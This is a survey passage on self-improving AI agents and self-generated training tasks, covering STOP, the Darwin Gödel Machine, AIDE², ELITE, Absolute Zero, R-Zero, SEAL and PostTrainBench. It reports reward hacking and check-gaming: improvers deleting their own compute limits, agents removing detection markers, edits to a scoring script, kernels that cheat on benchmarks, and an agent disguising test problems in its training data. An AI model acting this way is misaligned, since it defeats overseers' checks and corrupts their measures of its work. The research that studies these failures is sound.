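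### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested a short program that improves other programs. This improver I takes a function u that scores solutions, a solution s, and a language model L, and returns a new solution I(u, s, L). The first version asks the model for several improved solutions and returns the one with the highest score.

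STOP rates an improver by how good its results are, on average, over a set of tasks D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D

Since the improver is itself a program with a score, it can work on its own code. In round t, the previous improver receives itself as the solution and û as the scoring function:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L)

In the main test, a program has to predict the correct labels for new ten-bit strings from examples, a few of which are mislabeled. A correct label records whether an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. With GPT-4, average accuracy on unseen instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, accuracy fell, so the method depends on a model that can already write good search code.

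One improver that GPT-4 developed on this task also beat the original improver on five other tasks. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on logic formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. GPT-4 organised its searches with known techniques such as genetic algorithms. It also proposed some ways of structuring model calls that researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended.

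Zelikman and colleagues had to guard against reward hacking even at this small scale. They first put the limits on running time and model calls in the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

STOP scores an improver on how well it works on ordinary tasks, but an improver can get better at those tasks without getting better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues give this as one reason a run's results can get worse from one round to the next.

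### SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two systems from 2025 extended self-modification to complete software-engineering agents. One is SICA, a self-improving coding agent by Maxime Robeyns and two colleagues, in which the same agent solves coding problems and edits its own codebase. Zhang and colleagues classify it as hill climbing, a search that moves only to better versions. Such a search can get stuck, as can a program search without a varied population.

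The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) addresses this by keeping an archive of earlier agents. It starts from one simple agent with a shell and an editor that can view or replace only whole files, and then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts and propose one new feature.
3. Give the parent this proposal as a coding task, which it carries out in its own repository to produce a child.
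4. Test the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, the strongest candidates go on to 200 tasks in total.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit a repository.

The agent can change its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. As a simplified example, suppose this chance is proportional to a weight, equal to the agent's score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 40% and has three children gets a weight of 10, while one that scores 30% and has no children gets 30. The weaker agent is three times as likely to be the next parent.

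The archive keeps low-scoring agents as long as they can still edit code, which they must do to produce a child. A new editing tool, for example, may lower the score at first because the rest of the agent does not yet use it well. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents, and a hill-climbing search would have dropped both.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. This is a development score, but the best agent from this run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The evolved agent also did better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0%.

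Some of the changes were simple fixes to a crude editor, such as letting it show selected lines and replace a short piece of text. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and use another model call to pick the best attempt. Repeated attempts use more computation per task, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from better design.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every edit. Early progress was similar but soon levelled off. This suggests the rewritten agents were better at editing agents as well as at fixing bugs. In another control, the program kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, and one bad edit then made later progress harder. Both versions ended with lower scores than the full system.

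In a separate preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the method to reduce a kind of hallucination in which agents claimed to have used tools they had never run. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, reported that some agents instead removed the markers the check used to detect invented tool use. This raised their scores without solving the problem.

### Choosing better parents and editing the improver

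A high score does not guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. According to a survey by Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore chooses which agents to develop using a measure called clade-level metaproductivity, which it estimates from how well an agent's descendants do on tasks. HGM's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants.

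For example, suppose agent A solves 25 of 50 tasks and its children solve 45 of 150, while agent B solves 20 of 50 and its children solve 75 of 150. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores would put A first, but HGM would rank B higher because edits to B have led to better agents.

DGM relies on its agents doing the same kind of work, coding, both when they solve tasks and when they improve themselves. An agent for another field, such as marking essays, could get better at its job without getting any better at editing its own code. Hyperagents, from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, addresses this by putting the part that solves tasks and the part that proposes changes into one editable program, so a rewrite can also alter how the system proposes later rewrites. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this design with gains in more than one field.

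### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

DGM tested its agents on coding problems, while AIDE², from the company Weco AI, tests its agents on AI research and development. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model to a lower error. It edits code, runs it, reads a public score and repeats this until it has spent a fixed number of dollars. It then submits one solution, which the program scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores over T tasks:

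g(a) = (1/T) Σ r_t(x̂_t)

Here x̂_t is the solution that agent a submits for task t, and r_t is the private score.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The program keeps the rewrite if its grade is higher. The research agent never sees the private scores while it works, so it cannot tune its solutions to them.

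The tasks covered machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The starting agent, AIDE₀, was a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The outer loop used Weco's production agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and which the company's engineers had developed over two years.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the program accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

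The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues consider differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 small compared with the variation between runs, so one or more of the seven may have passed by luck. Still, using private scores prevented some mistakes, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the public scores.

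#### Results on other benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the versions on four benchmarks not used in the search. Each subscript is the step at which the program accepted that version, and the figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ (final) | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming-contest optimisation) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
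| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research codebases) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather-forecasting code) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final version beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, but its advantage over the production agent was less consistent. The two were level on FML-Bench, and the final version led by only about one standard error on MLE-Bench. Its lead on ALE-Bench was large, but the production agent did no better there than AIDE₀, so it was a weak baseline. On the single WeatherBench 2 task, both rewritten versions found much the same good solution in all three of their runs, while AIDE₀ and the production agent each came close in at most one of three. AIDE₈₅ clearly improved on AIDE₄₇ only on ALE-Bench.

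The new harness also helped stronger models on ALE-Bench. With a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new harness, while Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1796 in the original one. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

#### What the rewrites changed

AIDE₀ always developed its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work could descend from one early draft. AIDE₈₅ instead divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually chooses among them with UCB1, a standard rule that favours options with good results but gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. In its usual form, the rule picks the strategy i with the highest value of

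average score + √(2 ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen strategy i. Suppose that after 20 choices, one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 12 uses and another 0.60 over two. Their values are 1.41 and 2.33, so the agent tries the second one again. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes its best solution and develops it under a different strategy. This gives it a way out when one approach stalls, without throwing away a good solution.

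The other large change was to memory. AIDE₀ put the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, which sometimes grew too long for the model and ended the run. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary of recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have failed with errors, it adds up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

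One added rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

Another edit, included in AIDE₈₅, fixed one task's private scoring script, which crashed on all its test cases if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the script rather than exploiting it. But the patch could also raise the grade without improving any solution, and an agent that can repair its scoring script might also be able to tamper with it.

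#### Less reward hacking

To measure reward hacking, Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up kernels, a kind of task the search had not included. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into the training code of three models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran at least slightly faster on its own but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup during training.

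The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, although the grade did not measure this behaviour. The production agent's rate was also 39%. Across 38 combinations of kernel and model, these rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases, so the final version had only about three fewer cases than the production agent. The definition also includes honest failures, such as a kernel that is fast on the test input but slow on others.

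The cause of the fall is unknown. One plausible cause is an instruction that AIDE₈₅ adds whenever it asks the model for code, which says that private data will decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise.

#### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version becomes the one that the next round edits. In the eight-day run, however, the production agent made every proposal for improving the research agents, so one agent was improving another, related agent.

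The "ignition test" was a small experiment to check whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. AIDE₄₇ proposed the rewrites in one condition, and the production agent proposed them in the other. In both conditions, the research agent to be improved started as AIDE₄₇, and each condition had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grades were 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the improver and 0.782 with the production agent. AIDE₄₇ came close to its final grade after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, which would be a useful speedup if it held up. With only three runs on each side, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that enough further runs to settle it would cost too much. A comparison with AIDE₀ as the improver would show whether the first 47 steps had made the agent better at that role.

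### Tools built during a single task

Live-SWE-agent, a 2025 system, changes its harness while it works on a software issue, mostly by writing new tools for itself. It has no outer loop. For example, an agent tracing a bug through a large repository might write a tool that lists every call to a given function, then use it ten times before submitting a patch.

Many agents write scripts as they work, including SWE-agent, which wrote one to reproduce the sympy bug. A script that checks one bug is part of the work on that bug, whereas a general search tool gives the agent a new action for the rest of the task. These scripts are hard to classify because there is no sharp line between the two kinds.

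How long the change lasts also matters. Zhou and colleagues allow an agent to reuse an update within the same task, so Live-SWE-agent can count as self-evolving if the tools it writes improve the rest of its work. But if the next task starts from the original harness, those tools are lost, like the structures that Self-Discover writes for a single problem. Saving the tools would prevent this, but a tool that suits one repository may mislead the agent in another.

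### Choosing edits without benchmark scores

Most of the cost of these systems comes from testing each new agent on many tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) presents ELITE, a system that replaces these tests with a model's reading of the code and automatic checks that the new agent works at all.

In each round, the agent examines its own code for weaknesses, proposes seven improvements, and builds each one on a separate copy of the current agent. Automatic checks reject copies that do not compile or that include changes to off-limits files. A model then compares the surviving copies to see which improvements work together, overlap or conflict, and combines a compatible set into one new agent. The new agent replaces the old one if it passes a stricter set of checks, including a short trial of its tools and main program.

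In one round, for example, one copy of the agent could report whether a shell command had failed but timed out when the command printed too much. Another copy could read long outputs but did not report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct error code.

Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with DGM and HGM, starting each from the same agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three runs. DGM and HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and none of the three systems used the other two benchmarks.

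| System | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task runs during the search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE nearly matched DGM and HGM on the tasks used for the search and did better on other benchmarks. DGM and HGM gained over 26 points on SWE-bench Pro but almost nothing on the other benchmarks, which suggests that many of their edits helped only on the tasks used to select them. In DGM's original results, by contrast, an agent evolved on one benchmark also did well on another. However, the held-out sets were small subsets. Their scores move in steps of two points, which implies 50 tasks each, so ELITE's gain on SWE-bench Verified is about five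 tasks.

Scores still help when the aim is to do well on a particular set of tasks. One variant tested the seven copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best instead of combining them. This raised the SWE-bench Pro score to 91.7%, but the variant did worse than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. With the lower-scoring model Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE trailed DGM on SWE-bench Pro by more than four points.

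Without scores, ELITE also cannot detect when an edit makes the agent worse. Ren, Rong and colleagues later tested the successive versions from one run and found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the score, although the run as a whole raised it from 60.0% to 86.7%. Without the automatic checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% across the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

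### Rewriting the harness and training the weights

None of these systems change the model's weights, which limits what they can achieve. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) alternates between editing the harness and training the weights. The model first studies its failures and proposes new versions of its harness, and the program keeps the version that scores best. Reinforcement learning then trains the model in that harness. The tasks that the model never solved during training become the test set for the next round of harness edits, so those edits address the weaknesses that remain after training.

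Wei and colleagues ran two such rounds with the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its average score on three versions of SWE-bench rose from 57.8% to 64.8%. Harness edits alone raised the score to 60.1%, and training alone raised it to 61.9%.

On SWE-bench Verified, they also separated the final harness from the final weights:

| | Original weights | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 61.0% | 64.4% |
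| Final harness | 64.5% | 69.5% |

The new harness adds 3.5 points with the original weights and 5.1 with the final ones, so most of its benefit does not depend on the training. Together, the harness and the training add 1.6 points more than the sum of their separate gains, but this difference is not much larger than the variation between evaluation runs.

The model could propose its own harness edits without help from a stronger model, though using one improved the results. When Wei and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the edits instead, the final score on SWE-bench Verified was 71.6%. They did not test whether training had made the smaller model better at proposing edits. The training tasks came from existing collections of software issues, so the system could choose which ones to concentrate on but could not create new ones.

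## Models that produce their own training tasks

Reinforcement learning usually needs tasks that people have written or collected, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software issues with tests. Some systems instead create their own tasks, attempt them and use the results to update their weights rather than their harness.

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model improves. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) explains that if the model always solves a task or never solves it, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing from it. A system that writes its own tasks can try to write ones that the model solves only some of the time.

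*LongZero* (2026) traces the idea to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules of Go determine who won, but a system that invents other kinds of problems needs another way to tell which answers are right.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model act as both proposer and solver, with Python as the checker. Each task uses a short program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). Suppose p adds up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3], the output is 10. The solver may face three kinds of task:

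- **Deduction:** it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that fits. [3, 1] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], so Python runs the program on whatever the solver suggests.
- **Induction:** it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Python tests it on further pairs.

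For deduction and abduction, a round goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
2. Python runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give two different outputs.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks the answer.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights, with one reward for proposing and another for solving.

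The proposer can set problems it could not solve itself, because Python computes the answer. The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. "Zero" refers only to the lack of human-written tasks, since the model had already learned from large amounts of human text.

### Why the proposer aims for middling difficulty

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a valid task is

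r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right twice earns 0.75, and one that it gets right six times earns 0.25. The formula seems to favour tasks that are barely solvable, but a few attempts cannot distinguish a very hard task from an impossible one. If the solver's true chance of success is q, the expected reward over eight attempts is

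(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸.

| Chance of success, q | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The best task for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. If the solver's success rate is only 2%, all eight attempts usually fail and the proposer gets no reward.

This reward seems to matter less in practice than in theory. Zhao and colleagues' full method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on coding and mathematics from 39.8 to 46.8. When they trained only the solver, the score still reached 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when the proposer no longer saw earlier tasks, which suggests that the variety of tasks mattered more than well-judged difficulty. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) does not train the proposer at all.

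The best result came from a version of the same model specialised in code, whose score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although every training task was a Python program. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from human-selected problems, so the advantage over human data depends on the starting model. The Llama model once wrote, while reasoning, that its aim was to outsmart other machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such training still needs oversight.

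### R-Zero and its unreliable answers

*R-Zero* (2025) applies the loop to questions that no program can check. It trains a challenger and a solver in turns, freezing one while the other learns. The solver answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as the correct label. The challenger gets a higher reward for writing questions that the solver is uncertain about, as measured by how much its answers disagree.

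Suppose six of ten answers to a question are 12, three are 15 and one is 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, and training makes the solver more likely to answer 12 even if the right answer is 15.

After three rounds, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base had risen by 6.49 points. But VentureBeat reports that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. This decline follows from the design, because the challenger is rewarded most for questions the solver answers inconsistently, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. The score still rose, so a model can learn something from noisy labels, at least for a few rounds.

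The solver's accuracy during training is a poor measure of its progress. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, accuracy drops sharply each time the challenger supplies harder questions. Measuring improvement therefore requires a fixed set of outside problems.

### SEAL

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own study material. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a new text or a few worked examples and writes a "self-edit", which contains training data, instructions for the update such as the learning rate, or both. The program then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit:

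θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here SFT is supervised fine-tuning, SE is the self-edit and θ′ is the new set of weights. If a passage says that a bridge replaced a ferry in 1932, the self-edit might add that people crossed by boat before then. The updated model then has to answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, and the program tries each one separately and tests the result. The program then trains the model to produce more self-edits like the most successful one. Zweiger and colleagues chose this simple rule after finding GRPO unstable.

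On questions about Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own study material worked better than material from GPT-4.1. In a second test, on visual puzzles, the model wrote its self-edits by choosing from ready-made options, such as rotating the examples or training for longer. Attempts using these self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time after the outer loop had trained the model, up from 20% before. That test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings.

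SEAL relies more on people than Absolute Zero does, since people supply both the passages and the questions used to score each update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but that SEAL limits self-edits to data and settings for a fixed update rule.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) object to Absolute Zero on the grounds that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not what real software projects contain. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, they move the loop into real repositories. One model plays both roles. It receives a repository and its dependencies, but no issues and no instructions for running the tests.

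1. The planting role works out how to run the tests and selects some that pass.
2. It breaks the code by deleting parts of it or by undoing an old change from the project's history.
3. It removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug.
4. The program checks that the selected tests pass on the original code and that some fail on the broken code. It also restores each changed file on its own, and rejects the bug if this fixes no test, because that file was then irrelevant.
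5. The repairing role receives the broken code without its history. In place of a bug report, it sees the test changes that would undo step 3.
6. The program applies the repair, restores the original test files and runs them.

Suppose the planting role deletes the leap-year rule from a calendar library, along with the test for 29 February. The repairing role sees the deleted test and has to write the rule again. If its patch fails, the code with the failed patch becomes a new bug, similar to those that programmers introduce by accident.

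A valid bug earns 1.8 times Absolute Zero's reward, minus 0.8, and an invalid one earns −1. Wei, Sun and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored how often the repairs succeeded, and it worked almost as well. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that leaving the proposer untrained reduces performance only slightly.

Self-play started from a version of Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning, and raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of this gain would probably come from any reinforcement learning on software tasks, so a run with the same repositories and settings but human-written issues and tests is a more informative comparison. Self-play stayed ahead of that run throughout training. The skill also carried over to the benchmarks' descriptions of bugs in ordinary language, which the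 self-made tasks never included. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is about two points, which is much smaller than the overall gain but large enough to make the lead over human data less certain.

Training the model only to repair bugs, using bugs from earlier runs, worked less well than training it to both plant and repair them. Training it only to plant bugs made it worse at repairs.

### Tasks from past attempts

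Self-play SWE-RL plants bugs without analysing why earlier repairs failed. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses records of the agent's attempts, including its searches, edits and test runs, to decide what the agent should practise.

A second model reads successful and failed attempts and condenses recurring patterns into "skills". Each skill has a name, a description, the conditions for using it and a list of steps. For example, if the agent often changes a function without updating the code that calls it, a skill might include a step to search for every caller. The generator, which shares its weights with the solver, then builds a repair task around that weakness in a real repository. The program checks that the task is well formed, refers to code that exists, runs reliably and has at least one valid solution.

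The generator's reward does not depend directly on difficulty:

R = V × cos(g, G)

V is 1 for a valid task and 0 otherwise. The vector g is the direction in which training on the task would push the weights, and G is the average direction for a set of trusted tasks. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. A task therefore earns a high reward if training on it should also help with the trusted tasks. The trusted tasks come from an existing benchmark, so the method still relies on some tasks that the model didn't produce.

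Xiao and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen3.5-9B, with 12,000 training tasks per round. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the untrained agent scored 42.6%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 43.2% | 42.0% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Absolute Zero | 44.2% | 45.0% | 44.4% | – | – |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 48.0% |
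| Socratic-SWE | 46.2% | 48.4% | 50.4% | 51.6% | 52.0% |

Xiao and colleagues adapted the competing methods to software repair themselves, and the original developers might have achieved better results with them. Some differences are also tiny. On one benchmark, R-Zero's final score is only four tasks below the untrained agent's, although it also ended lower on the other three.

The skills account for much of Socratic-SWE's advantage, since without them it reached 46.2% after three rounds. It scored 49.8% when the 9-billion-parameter model extracted the skills itself, so it did not need a stronger model for that step.

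### Why the gains level off

Socratic-SWE gained 3.6 points in its first round and 0.4 in its fifth. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed pool of repositories, in which the generator gradually runs out of new weaknesses to target. Adding repositories might extend the gains, but the researchers did not test this.

Progress can stop sooner if the tasks lose variety. When Wei, Sun and colleagues only asked the model to plant bugs, it made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and learned little from repairing them. Telling it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes helped. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for repetition from the challenger's reward.

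Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a capable enough proposer can earn the highest reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random a fifth of the time, whatever the solver does. Banning random tests would not prevent this, since the proposer could make the result depend on the exact text of the solver's code. It could also set longer and longer multiplications, which stay at the right difficulty however good the solver becomes. These strategies are theoretical, and they do not report that their model found them. They still recommend limiting self-play and basing it on varied, real code, whereas in chess or Go more self-play can keep improving the player.

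New training can also erase old abilities, which researchers call forgetting. The evidence from these systems is thin. Absolute Zero improved plain Qwen2.5-7B on most benchmarks but lowered its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, from 73.2 to 71.3, which could be chance. Wei, Sun and colleagues expect long self-play to damage a model's ordinary language, because nothing in the training pushes the two roles to keep writing as people do. The cause of forgetting can also be hard to trace because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a change to the weights can affect many decisions.

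### With and without an exact checker

Absolute Zero's labels stay correct however hard the tasks become, because Python can determine the exact output of a deterministic program. Tests in a repository are less reliable, but their results still don't depend on the solver's judgment. R-Zero relies entirely on votes among the solver's own answers. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero was the only method in the table to finish below its starting point, and they suggest that votes are too noisy to judge partial repairs. The methods also differ in other ways, so the checker may not fully explain the result.

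Some systems try to reduce errors in the labels they generate. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use tools, keeps a task only if the solver's repeated answers agree with the generator's. This removes many doubtful labels, but not errors that the generator and solver share. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that earlier methods often did poorly on open-domain questions, so it lets both roles use a search engine. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

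When a model writes better questions, the answers can be harder to check. In *SCOPE* (2026), a challenger model wrote tasks from a document about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in 2015. In the first round, it asked which hurricane the ship was near and how many of the crew died. By the third round, it asked whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. A program can check the first-round answers against the document, but the later question calls for research and an argument, which a person or model has to judge.

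## Benchmarks on machine-learning repositories

Researchers designed the self-training procedures described in the last section, such as Absolute Zero's reward for tasks of medium difficulty. Another group of benchmarks tests whether agents can do some of that design work. The agent receives a model, or code that trains or runs one, and has to improve it.

Each SWE-bench task comes with an existing human fix and tests that show whether a patch works. When the task is to lower a model's error, no correct patch exists in advance, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible. The evaluator has to run the changed code, measure the resulting model's error and compare it with a baseline. This can take hours, and two runs of the same code can give different scores.

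MLE-bench, an early example, consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note in *PostTrainBench* that later agents reached medal level in up to 47% of them. Chi and colleagues object that agents win such competitions by preparing the data well and combining several models, without editing the learning algorithm. RE-Bench, from METR, is closer to AI research. It compares agents with human experts on seven tasks, which include writing code for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

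### Post-training a model in ten hours

PostTrainBench tests how well an agent can improve a small base model, which has had only its initial training, on one benchmark. The agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the benchmark's test questions or submit a different model. A language model inspects each run for cheating, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. The 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks.

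In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent collected 203,178 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched test problems. Training was only 38% complete when the command timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and found that a missing file stopped the test from running. After the agent fixed this, the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent started a last round of training on 30,000 examples, and the resulting model scored 37.3%.

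The table gives scores from March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent. The average covers all seven benchmarks, with more weight on those where official post-training helps least.

| Models | Average | Function calling | School mathematics | Python functions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, standard prompts | 7.5% | 1.5% | 20.4% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| Base models, plain prompts with examples | 18.1% | 1.7% | 45.0% | 31.5% | 5.1% |
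| Base models trained by Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 75.9% | 41.0% | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Official post-trained releases | 51.1% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 71.5% | 29.2% |

Opus 4.6 tripled the base models' average score, but this overstates what the models learned. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a few examples in the prompt correct much of that without training. Opus 4.6's models scored 5.1 points higher than untrained models given such examples (second row), and all of that lead comes from function calling, which means writing correct tool calls. On the other six benchmarks taken together, Opus 4.6's models did slightly worse.

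Agents beat official releases on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's post-trained version scores 67%. However, Google also needed its version to chat, write code and follow safety rules, while the agent only had to raise one score.

Rank and colleagues also examined the agents' training scripts. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. Otherwise, the agents worked on the data and the settings. Many stopped well before the ten-hour limit, though within each harness, agents that worked longer tended to score higher.

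Opus 4.6, the best agent, also broke the rules most often. The inspecting model flagged it for using test material 12 times in 84 runs. In one case, the agent had put test problems into the training data and changed the function names. The inspecting model can make mistakes, so the true number may be higher or lower.

Scores rose quickly with new models, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 about six months later. The March results may therefore be weak evidence of how agents perform in late 2026.

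### Improving published research code

PostTrainBench agents start from an empty folder, whereas researchers more often build on someone else's code. Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney (2026), in *DeltaML-Bench*, collected 48 tasks from published papers in fields such as computer vision and time-series forecasting. The agent receives the paper, its repository, the dataset and the published result, which it has to beat. For a measure of error, the score is

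100 × (published error − agent's error) / published error,

with a minimum of zero. One forecasting task has a published error of 0.427, so an agent that lowered it to 0.410 would score 4.0.

The published figure is a convenient but imprecise baseline because rerunning the original code can give a different result, as Ning and colleagues found with their image classifier.

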